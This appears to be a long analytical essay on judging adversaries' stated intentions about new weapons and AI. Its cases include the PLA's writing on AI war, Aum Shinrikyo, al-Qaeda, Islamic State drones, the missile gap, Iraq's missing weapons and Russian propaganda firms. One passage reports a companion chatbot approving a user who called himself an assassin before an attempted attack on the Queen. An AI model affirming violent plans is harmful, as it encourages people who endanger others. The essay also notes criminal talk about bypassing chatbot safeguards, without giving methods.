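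Stalin also received other warnings besides Flyorov's letter. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive's note to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, says that both scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov's reasoning was good, but it is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

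Silence on a criminal forum is usually a reason to lower a forecast, because members who are about to adopt AI tend to ask each other for help. The silence Flyorov noticed was a reason to raise the forecast, because scientists who join a secret project stop publishing. Before interpreting silence, an analyst has to decide whether the project would make people talk more or less. AI companies also withhold research to protect their profits, so a similar silence about AI would be weaker evidence of a military project.

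### Who writes about "intelligentised" war in China

CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* explains that Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation; "informatisation", the use of information technology to command forces and guide weapons; and "intelligentisation", which centres on AI. Chinese authors have written a great deal about the third phase, but their texts differ widely in authority.

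Speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader, set official goals. The journal *China Military Science* is authoritative, while the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces (the PLA), prints articles by individual officers and researchers. Kania, a PLA specialist, warns that PLA writers use even the word "intelligentisation" inconsistently.

Foreign readers can easily mistake one of these authors' views for those of the whole military. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) described an article on air warfare as an "internal Chinese military report", though the armed forces' newspaper had published it the previous September. A US Air Force research institute that translated the article said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". That may be true in the sense that the editors found its views acceptable, but they can also accept opposing views. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter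 and Kerrigan, 2021) concluded that Chinese writers were still debating how AI would affect war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (NIDS, 2022), from Japan's defence research institute, also found a vigorous debate over where intelligentised warfare belongs in the history of war.

Analysts can use FitzGerald's method for studying Ogarkov to tell doctrine from debate in Chinese texts. She compared the wording of the same passages in 1978, 1982 and 1985, treated a dropped or altered sentence as a possible change of view, and checked whether other marshals repeated the new position. An idea that spreads from one author to senior commanders and then to training manuals is probably becoming doctrine. Exercises and tenders provide further evidence.

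This method may become less reliable. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) reports that new regulations on military theory took effect in March 2026, covering how the PLA manages such work and what it publishes. If Chinese authors agree more or stop writing about a subject, the cause may be tighter control rather than a change in their beliefs.

Some Chinese ideas also come from foreign writing or closely resemble it. Watts quotes a 2001 Chinese textbook as saying that high-technology conventional weapons can have strategic effects similar to those of nuclear weapons. Ogarkov wrote nearly the same thing 17 years earlier. The textbook's conclusion may have been reached independently, or it may have come from Soviet or American writing. If it was borrowed, an analyst who counts the Soviet, American and Chinese versions as separate judgements is counting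 one judgement three times.

Zhang, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, reviewed Marshall's biography in *推动美国国防战略调整的幕后之手* (2018). He recommends learning from Marshall's methods but warns that they can exaggerate threats. At least some Chinese strategists therefore know that American officials look for forecasts in foreign military writing, and they could write with those readers in mind.

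Translation also causes delays. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily* published a full-page article on how war would change with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. According to the introduction to a later translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), the article got little attention in the West, and a partial translation that appeared a year later contained errors. AI can change a lot in a year, but faster translation would solve only part of the problem, since the CIA translated the Soviet theorists promptly and still underestimated them.

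### Which Chinese expectations can already be checked

Xi's 2017 goals for the PLA included achieving basic mechanisation and making progress towards informatisation by 2020. Neither goal concerned AI directly, and because "basic" and "progress" have no clear thresholds, the PLA could claim success almost whatever happened.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reports that the PLA considers intelligentisation essential to its most ambitious goal, matching or surpassing the US military by the middle of the century. Success would be easier to judge in this case, but not for more than twenty years. Other expectations have no date. The article on air warfare calls the future of such warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", which no event could prove wrong.

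Modest predictions are easier to check. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes a *PLA Daily* article that expected ChatGPT to help with basic tasks such as data analysis and decision support. PLA units have since published tenders for AI systems for such tasks. The prediction was right about demand, but the tenders don't show whether the systems proved useful in operations.

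Chinese experts also warn of technological obstacles to military AI, according to CSET's review of Chinese-language journal articles. Since official policy favours optimism, these warnings deserve more weight than articles praising AI, although experts who want funding also have a reason to say that China is behind.

The PLA's optimism about AI may come more from its needs than from the technology. The Takshashila Institution argues that PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for a lack of combat experience, and that this view may hide weaknesses in training and in cooperation between the services. If so, their optimism is weak evidence that AI will work as they hope, but better evidence that the PLA will keep trying to use it.

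Whether the PLA has the capacity to meet its goals is again a separate question. Wang and colleagues identify integration, or fitting AI into real operations, as the key to those goals. The Soviet Union had trouble with the same step in Afghanistan, where its forces couldn't link their sensors, commanders and weapons. China has far more money and better computers than the Soviet Union had, but *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes continuing disagreement among specialists over whether the PLA can overcome its cultural and organisational problems. Exercises in which units use AI under realistic conditions would help to settle that disagreement in a way that more articles about intelligentised war would not.

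## What extremist groups say about new weapons and AI

Armies write about future weapons mostly for their own officers, while extremist groups also address recruits and enemies. Extremist leaders often say openly which weapons they want. In the best-documented cases they did want those weapons, but this did not reliably predict which ones they would manage to use.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project.

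Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, said openly that he expected a catastrophe. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how his prophecy changed. He first taught that the cult could prevent an apocalypse, then that only its members would survive one, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which all the cult's candidates lost. That spring Asahara declared that only mass destruction could purify the world, and members set up laboratories to make biological weapons. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara spoke publicly from 1993 of making sarin to defend the cult, and members had songs that praised sarin as sacred.

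The cult's members were also fascinated by plasma guns and by giant mirrors in space that would reflect the sun's rays. They went to Serbia to research earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. They tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, travelled to central Africa to look for the Ebola virus, and made sarin. Of these eight weapons, only sarin caused mass casualties. A forecaster who correctly judged that Asahara was sincere, and therefore expected the weapons to work, would have been wrong about most of them.

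Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Members released what they hoped were biological weapons in 1990 and 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation.

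Sarin took much less time. Members first made it in 1993, and on 27 June 1994 they released it in Matsumoto, killing seven people. Their targets were judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult. Asahara's public remarks about sarin therefore came between six and 18 months before the attack. His intention to use biological weapons was just as real, but a forecast based on it would have been a false alarm for five years.

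The cult's leaders often misjudged what they could do. Members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study. Even a spy whom Asahara trusted might therefore have passed on overly optimistic forecasts. The leaders also did most of the important work themselves, which helped keep it secret but prevented them from using other members' skills.

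Asahara gave a date for the final war and kept bringing it forward, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. But he ordered the subway attack on 18 March 1995 after learning that the police would probably raid the cult, so the prophecy doesn't explain the timing. In 1990, police activity had the opposite effect. When officers arrested three leaders for land fraud, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know about. Lead time can depend on what the police do as well as on how quickly a group solves technical problems.

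### What the Japanese authorities could have seen

The authorities had physical evidence as well as Asahara's sermons. After the cult's failed anthrax release in 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tokyo Gas Attack* recounts that a month after the Matsumoto attack, police scientists found traces of sarin at a building the cult used. From the autumn of 1994, anonymous letters to the media blamed the cult for Matsumoto, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Newspapers also linked the cult to sarin before the subway attack.

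A sermon about sarin could have been just for show, and the anonymous letters could have come from one of the cult's many enemies. The traces were much stronger evidence because they suggested that somebody at the site had the gas. Together with the sermons, they pointed to a group that wanted to use sarin and could make it. The law was one obstacle to acting on this evidence. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a newspaper column in which David Ignatius writes that the police could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

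Yuki and colleagues warn that a correct but partial understanding of Aum Shinrikyo at the time would probably have been misleading. For example, an analyst who knew in 1993 about every failed biological attack could reasonably have dismissed the cult as incompetent, a year before its sarin attack in Matsumoto. They recommend treating such failures as a warning, because the cult kept trying until something worked. Bleek draws a similar lesson. However, both conclusions come from a single group that eventually succeeded, and other groups have persisted without success.

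### Al-Qaeda and the weapons its enemies feared

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Afghanistan, bought two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy of al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had been the main user of one of them (ArtsJournal, 2004).

In an April 1999 memo to al-Qaeda's military commander, al-Zawahiri wrote about chemical and biological weapons, admitting that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern that people could make such weapons simply, from easily available materials.

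The memo is good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted these weapons, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. But his belief that the weapons were easy to make came from the West, so the memo is poor evidence for that claim, and an American analyst could not have used it as independent confirmation of American opinion.

Asahara drew the opposite conclusion from similar American warnings. After Aum's repeated failures, he decided that the United States was exaggerating the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that American officials were that cunning, but agrees that biological attacks are harder than people often suggest. Asahara's explanation was probably wrong, but his view of the difficulty was more realistic than al-Zawahiri's because he had seen his own followers fail.

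Al-Qaeda's ambition was plain long before anyone found the memo. Harmouch (2026) writes that its leaders saw acquiring such weapons as an obligation, and that bin Laden called this a "Muslim religious duty". According to a photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Zawahri still a dark force in global jihad* (2014), bin Laden said in an interview published in November 2001 that al-Qaeda already had nuclear and chemical weapons.

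Al-Qaeda's programme was much more modest than the claims. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* quotes Cullison's finding that the programme's proposed start-up budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri began by reading foreign medical journals, including decades-old articles. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, reports evidence that al-Qaeda experimented with crude chemical weapons, explored biological ones and repeatedly tried to get radioactive material. The group never carried out a nuclear or biological attack.

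The small start-up budget could also have misled a forecaster, because a group may find more money or better staff after a project begins. The WMD Commission, an official review of American intelligence, found that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been further along than American agencies believed before the war in Afghanistan.

For a time, al-Qaeda seemed to have carried out its threats. In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters contained phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to CTC Sentinel (2026), they influenced President George W. Bush's view of the terrorist threat, but the FBI eventually determined that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher on biological weapons. An analyst checking al-Qaeda's stated expectations against events that autumn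 would have wrongly credited the group with the attack. Bin Laden claimed to have such weapons just weeks after the letters, when the claim would have been especially easy to believe.

The same computer was also used in a plot that succeeded. In May 2001 someone typed a letter on it asking Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan commander and enemy of al-Qaeda, to give an interview to a journalist called Karim Touzani (Cullison and Higgins, 2001, *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years*). On 9 September two men posing as journalists fatally wounded Massoud with a bomb. One of them had a passport in Touzani's name, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

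Although the memo was a candid message to a colleague and the letter was a lie written for an enemy, only the plan behind the letter succeeded. To kill Massoud, al-Qaeda needed a false identity, a bomb and two men willing to die, and it knew how to get all three. It didn't have the skills to make a biological weapon. When a forecaster has good evidence of what a group wants, a useful next question is how many new things the group would have to learn.

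### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, adopted drones quickly. In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers took one of its drones back to their base to inspect it, and a bomb hidden inside killed them. *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, 2017) explains that the soldiers had no reason to suspect a bomb because nobody had carried out this type of attack before. In January 2017 the group released a video showing nearly a dozen examples of modified commercial drones dropping munitions on its enemies. The Combating Terrorism Center judged the drops fairly accurate.

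The group increasingly talked about drones before these attacks. MEMRI's *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones*, written when the group was launching its first attack drones, reports that drones had become a major theme of its videos and discussions over the previous few months. An analyst who noticed this would have had a few months' warning.

The videos were more convincing than bin Laden's interview because many of them contained footage that the group had filmed from drones, often of suicide attacks. Filming it required working aircraft and people who could fly them, so the footage demonstrated capacity as well as interest, and the group could use that capacity for a related task. The January video showed that the group could drop munitions from drones. It was less useful for estimating how often the drones hit their targets, because propagandists choose their best footage.

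Other evidence shows that the group was organised to use drones on a large scale. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program*, 21 internal documents recovered in the Iraqi city of Mosul show how the group managed the programme and assembled its drones. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq* describes an extensive network for buying civilian drones, citing research from West Point. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) is the main study of how the group supplied and expanded the programme.

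This evidence was much stronger than talk, but outsiders got most of it late. Rassler and colleagues published the documents in January 2017, three months after the first killings. Sellers could have seen the group's orders earlier, but an order for a camera drone looks much the same whether it comes from a wedding photographer or a front for Islamic State.

Extremists were also interested in drones long before the attacks. MEMRI describes about ten years of experiments by groups such as Hizbullah, Hamas and al-Qaeda. An analyst who expected Islamic State's kind of drone attack soon after the first of these experiments would have waited most of a decade. During that time, shops began to sell cheap drones that anyone could fly. Islamic State only had to modify a product that already worked, whereas Aum had tried to make its own biological weapons from scratch.

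For this reason, forecasts of extremists' drone use often start with the technology. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, published in March 2025, considers how changes to drones and their components during the war in Ukraine could help extremists attack on a larger scale, at higher speed or from further away. This approach gives warning even if extremists say nothing, but it can't show which group will act first. A forecaster can use it to estimate when a technique will become available to extremists, then look for signs such as purchases and footage to estimate who will adopt it.

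### What extremists have said about AI and done with it

AI is even easier to get than a drone, since many chatbots are free. Extremists began to use it for propaganda almost as soon as the public did. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies remove terrorist material, reported in November 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist online spaces (*Early Terrorist Experimentation with Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). This was a small part of the material the organisation finds each year, and it considered the use of AI still at an early stage.

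Supporters soon taught each other about AI. In 2023, a group that gives technical advice to Islamic State's supporters published a guide to using generative AI securely. Early in 2024, a media group aligned with al-Qaeda announced online workshops on AI. Guides and workshops take more work than boasts, so they are better evidence that these groups expect AI to be useful. But the Islamic State guide was about privacy, and cybercriminals had a similar worry in 2023 about who could read what they typed. The guide shows that the group expected supporters to use chatbots, but not for what purpose.

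In March 2024, days after Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, a supporter circulated a video about the attack with an AI-generated newsreader. The Washington Post later reported that it was one of a series of such broadcasts. By then AI was at least somewhat useful for propaganda, because a supporter could produce something like a television bulletin without a presenter or a studio. It is much harder to measure whether these videos recruit anyone.

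Extremists' talk about using AI for propaganda gave little or no advance warning of its use. Supporters were already making AI images when the first guides appeared in 2023, because anyone can try an image generator within minutes. A forecaster would have done better to watch for the release of free tools than to wait for extremists to recommend them.

Some supporters have also taken ideas from their enemies' fears, as al-Zawahiri did. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported a post on a pro-Islamic State website that urged supporters to use AI. Its author mentioned intelligence agencies' worries about AI's effect on recruitment and told readers to "make their nightmares into reality". The post shows that its author wanted to use AI and had read about those worries, but it is not independent evidence that AI helps recruitment.

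Evidence that people have used AI to plan attacks comes mainly from police and court documents. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information while planning it. The FBI considered the case a suicide rather than an act of terrorism. That May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. He believed that people should not have children, and the FBI called the bombing terrorism. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, prosecutors said the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

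These cases show that attackers have consulted chatbots, but not that AI made the attacks possible, cheaper or larger. Both men might have found what they wanted with a search engine. If AI helped at all, it helped only with preparing the attacks, not with carrying them out. An analyst who counted every mention of AI in a case file as "AI-enabled terrorism" would therefore date the first operational use of AI too early.

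Neither man had a known link to the groups that had published guides and announced workshops, and that material was mostly about propaganda and security. An analyst who watched only those groups would have had no warning of either case. But companies that run chatbots could, in principle, see the men's questions before the attacks.

### People who disclose their plans before attacking alone

Someone who plans an attack alone has no workshops or supply network for analysts to watch, but often tells another person about the plan. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. In 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends of their intention. In 79%, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology.

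These figures may overstate how often lone attackers disclose their plans. The sample includes people the police caught before they attacked, and someone who talks about a plan is more likely to be caught. After an attack, relatives may also remember a vague remark as a clear warning.

The figures, like the 65% from the hacker forums, measure recall. Even if they are accurate, precision is much lower because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people post in extremist channels and five of them will carry out an attack within a year. Four of those five post a threat first, and so do 2% of the others, who are angry, boasting or joking. Attackers then post four threats and everyone else posts about 2,000, so about one threat in 500 comes from a future attacker.

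In this example, threats are 40 times as common among attackers as among other users, a much higher likelihood ratio than hacker forums have provided. A threat justifies looking more closely at the person who made it, but not predicting an attack. A user's silence lowers the chance that they will attack only slightly, because almost none of the silent users would have attacked anyway.

Gill and colleagues' 64% concerns people who told their family or friends. Unlike a stranger reading a post, family and friends may know whether the person often says such things, has recently lost a job or has bought a weapon. Anonymous posts are a different and probably less informative signal, so the 64% does not describe them. As with Aum, a statement is stronger evidence when there are also signs of preparation.

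Chatbots have become another place where people disclose their plans. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on Replika that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied approvingly. On Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In 2023 a British court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

An AI company that reads such messages has the same problem as the analyst in the example, but with far more users to assess. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The attacker's motive was not clearly ideological, but a company searching for extremists would face the same choice about whom to report.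 If OpenAI had reported every user who wrote similar messages, it would have reported this one, but the police would also have had to investigate many people who were never going to attack anyone.

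## Deception, self-deception and repeated reports

Most people who post threats online mislead the police unintentionally, but other adversaries mislead deliberately, to frighten an enemy or hide a weakness. Some exaggerate to their own superiors, so even a stolen private document can be wrong. Others only repeat what outsiders have written. The best-documented cases involve weapons and propaganda, but a forecaster of AI misuse faces the same problems.

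### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Over the next few months it launched the first two artificial satellites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating. Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

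The tests and satellites were real and expensive, so they were good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a long-range missile. They were much weaker evidence of how many missiles the factories would make, and American forecasts of that number were far too high. In late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast to 36 by the end of that year. The Soviets had deployed two by then, though Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at four. On either figure, the "missile gap" that Americans feared did not exist, because the United States had more ICBMs throughout.

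It is hard to say how much Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the alarm over a missile gap. According to Military Wiki, American estimates of Soviet missiles grew after his remark about sausages, but the Air Force was already forecasting 500 Soviet missiles in late 1957. The CIA (1975) traces the controversy to a special estimate, made after the satellite launches, which suggested that the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. The CIA's internal paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) attributes the alarm mainly to the real Soviet successes of 1957 and to public comparisons of possible Soviet forces with planned American ones.

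Those comparisons were misleading because the forecasts mostly described how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, not how many they would. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had described "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new estimate was the first to give a probable number. The Air Force also gained from high estimates, and John F. Kennedy used them in his presidential campaign. British intelligence had much the same evidence but made different assumptions, and its ICBM estimates were more accurate.

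Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were nearly worthless as evidence, since he had a reason to make them whether he had two missiles or 200. The best check was to look for something a large force couldn't do without, such as launch sites. At first the Americans had photographed too little of the Soviet Union for this to work. Suppose the Soviets had either five missile bases at unknown locations or none, and spy planes had photographed 5% of the possible sites. The planes would have missed all five bases 77% of the time, so finding nothing would lower a 50% forecast only to 44%. If satellites then raised the coverage to half of the possible sites, the chance of missing all five bases would fall to 3%, and finding nothing would lower the original 50% forecast to 3%.

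The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the estimates. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reports the first positive identification of Soviet deployment sites. It also counts 39 launches from the main Soviet test range between January and mid-September 1961, with many more failures than in any earlier period, though Khrushchev had not mentioned failures in his boasts.

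### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors found none of this.

*Regime Strategic Intent* is a chapter of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the team led by Charles Duelfer that searched for the weapons. It explains that Iraq lost almost all of its capability in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, hoped to revive the programmes after the United Nations lifted its economic sanctions. To get them lifted, he had to convince the world that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran, which he considered Iraq's main enemy, to suspect he still had some. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives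 in the 1980s and that his arsenal had deterred American forces from going further in 1991. In his view, the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion about the weapons made Iran more cautious.

Most of this account comes from captured officials, many of them afraid of prosecution. Two of them said that Saddam never spoke openly of deceiving or bluffing the world. Concern for his own safety may also explain why he obstructed inspectors, since the UN inspections of the late 1990s intruded on the services that protected him.

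Saddam had reasons to obstruct inspectors even without weapons. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would obstruct them if he had weapons and a 70% chance if he didn't. His obstruction would then raise a forecaster's estimate that he had weapons from 50% to only 56%.

A well-placed spy might not have helped much. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports Duelfer's finding that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. One of these officers could have honestly told the CIA that it probably did.

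American analysts also misread Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US agencies judged they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story.

The analysts were right to give Iraq's statement little weight, since Iraq would have said the same thing in either case. But they were wrong to treat it as support for the nuclear theory, and they largely set aside the tubes' match with the rockets. Suppose tubes meant for rockets would match the rocket tubes Iraq had declared 90% of the time, and tubes meant for centrifuges only 10% of the time. An analyst who was 80% confident in the nuclear theory should have dropped to 31% after seeing the match.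 If analysts would read both an admission and a denial as confirming their theory, neither is evidence for it. Analysts can avoid this mistake by writing down what would count against their theory before they read the next report.

The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons rested almost entirely on one informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who made it up. Defence Department officials failed to vet him, and CIA analysts trusted him partly because his story fitted what they already believed. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that a CIA officer claimed to have warned the agency's director, George Tenet, against relying on him. Tenet did not recall the warning. Another senior official knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know that he was the main source.

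Curveball lied on his own, not as part of Saddam's deception. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) distinguishes "local" deception, such as one informant lying for money, from "global" deception, in which an adversary coordinates false evidence across many channels. A single report can look the same in both cases. But global deception should produce a consistent pattern across informants, intercepted messages and photographs, while a lone liar's story is unlikely to turn up independently elsewhere. Analysts could have asked how much of the evidence for mobile factories would remain without Curveball, and found that almost none would.

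A source's agreement with expectations is a poor reason to trust it, because a competent deceiver will try to tell people what they expect to hear. Heuer (1981) concludes in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is much easier to mislead people by reinforcing their beliefs than by changing them. In the Second World War, British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The attempt failed because the Germans would not believe that the agent had turned against them, however obvious he made it.

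### A propaganda firm and its paymasters

The writer of a private document has less reason to fool outsiders, but may still want to fool a superior, as Aum Shinrikyo's members did. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes a study of Saddam's regime which found that his weapons scientists always reported the next wonder weapon to be "right around the corner" because they feared for their lives. According to the study, even Saddam was never quite sure of the truth.

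Money can have a similar effect. In 2024 journalists obtained internal files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian company that runs propaganda campaigns for the Kremlin. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe one of the files, a video that resembles a film trailer. In it, the head of the project wears a camouflage-patterned hoodie with "Russian Ideological Troops" on the sleeve, and captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks".

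Thomas Rid, who studies information warfare at Johns Hopkins University, examined the leaked files in "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", an article for *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that Russia's propagandists mislead the Kremlin as well as the West, because they exaggerate the effects of their work to the officials who pay for it.

A firm can do this without inventing any numbers. Suppose it truthfully reports posting 10 million comments. If 5% of them reach a real person, and one reader in a thousand changes their mind, the campaign has persuaded 500 people. An official who wants to show success may never ask how many people were persuaded. An analyst who reads the stolen report can treat it as fairly good evidence of what the firm did, and look for the effects elsewhere, such as in website traffic records or opinion polls.

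A firm that exaggerates can still do harm. VSquare, a Central European investigative news site, reported on a later leak that shows SDA carefully planning a provocation in Europe. Serbian courts convicted three men of carrying it out and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. According to Schemes' *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the files also cover vandalism in Germany and France and interference in Armenian elections. Police and courts provide evidence of such operations that doesn't depend on the firm's own account, but they don't test whether its comments persuade anyone.

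Publicity may add to the threat. Rid told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that collective fear of influence operations helps explain why so many contractors run them, and called this a "feedback loop". Alarmed news coverage presumably also makes it easier for those contractors to convince officials that their operations work.

### When adversaries repeat what they read

The al-Qaeda deputy al-Zawahiri got the idea from his enemies' warnings that biological weapons were easy to make. Criminals and officers likewise read the news, company announcements and security reports about AI, so they may be repeating everyone else's expectations.

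In circular reporting, a claim comes back to analysts through several channels and seems to gain support each time. Suppose a security company forecasts that AI will soon write most malware. A newspaper covers the forecast, a forum member repeats it, and a second company quotes the post as evidence of what criminals expect. The first company may then cite the second company's report as confirmation of its own forecast.

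Suppose an analyst gives an event a 10% chance and receives three reports, each of which would triple the odds by itself. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. If all three are based on the same article, the odds should triple only once, to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

Reports from secret sources can also repeat public information. Iraq's intelligence service assigned 150 officers to Iran, but according to *Regime Strategic Intent* its agents often passed off openly available information as intelligence, which allowed disinformation to reach the leadership. Iraqi officers also studied foreign weapons in publications by the British company Jane's. A captured Iraqi file on Iranian missiles could therefore have contained a Western estimate, which an American analyst might have mistaken for an independent Iraqi one.

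The best way to tell whether a report only repeats another is to trace its claim back to the earliest version and ask what that writer could have known at first hand. If two reports share an unusual phrase or the same mistake, one probably copied the other. A forum post is less likely to be a repeat if it contains details that only a user of the tool would have, such as where it failed and what the writer tried next. If most posts about a tool appear in the week after a newspaper article, forum members are probably reacting to the article.

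### Companies that count criminal talk

Security companies publish many of the most widely quoted figures on criminals' interest in AI. In March 2025 KELA, a company that monitors criminal forums and channels, announced that mentions of malicious AI tools had risen 200% in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) reports this and a 52% rise in discussions of bypassing chatbots' safeguards.

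A 200% rise means that mentions tripled, but the article gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 1,000 to 3,000 or from a million to three million. It may also partly reflect more talk overall. If KELA had monitored twice as many equally active channels in 2024 as in 2023, mentions per channel would have risen by only 50%. The count also depends on the search terms. A search for "WormGPT" finds advertisements, jokes, links to news stories and complaints from cheated customers. Because many criminal AI products were fakes or thin wrappers, complaints alone could raise the count.

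Flashpoint, another company in this business, published a much larger number. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions in the first half of 2026. The article first describes them as "involving criminal AI toolkits" and later as "centred on AI". These descriptions are not equivalent, since a criminal who asks how to fix ordinary code with ChatGPT is discussing AI but not a criminal toolkit.

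The number works out at about 120,000 discussions a day. For comparison, Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of a little over 100 million posts, covering all subjects and more than 15 years, and found fewer than 100,000 threads about AI from a three-year period. A thread can contain many posts, and Flashpoint may watch far more channels and may also count automated advertisements and reposts. A forecaster who doesn't know the search terms, the unit or the total can't tell whether 22 million is a lot.

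Both companies sell something that the figures make more attractive. KELA's head of AI research said that organisations "must adopt AI-driven defenses". Flashpoint's chief executive said that "primary-source intelligence" on adversaries, which Flashpoint sells, was the only way to keep pace with them. The figures may still be accurate, but, like the Air Force's missile estimates, they should be compared with numbers from someone who has less to gain.

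Hughes and colleagues criticise the broader habit of exaggerating a technology's power when warning about it, which they call "criti-hype". They argue that such warnings help AI companies attract investment and encourage regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. They mainly target predictions of catastrophe from very advanced AI, but a security company has a similar incentive to make criminal AI sound impressive.

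They also think the role of chatbots without safeguards in teaching people to hack is overstated. Beginners join forums for knowledge, but also for company and a sense of identity, which a chatbot can't supply. Mentions of criminal chatbots could therefore multiply without many more people learning to hack.

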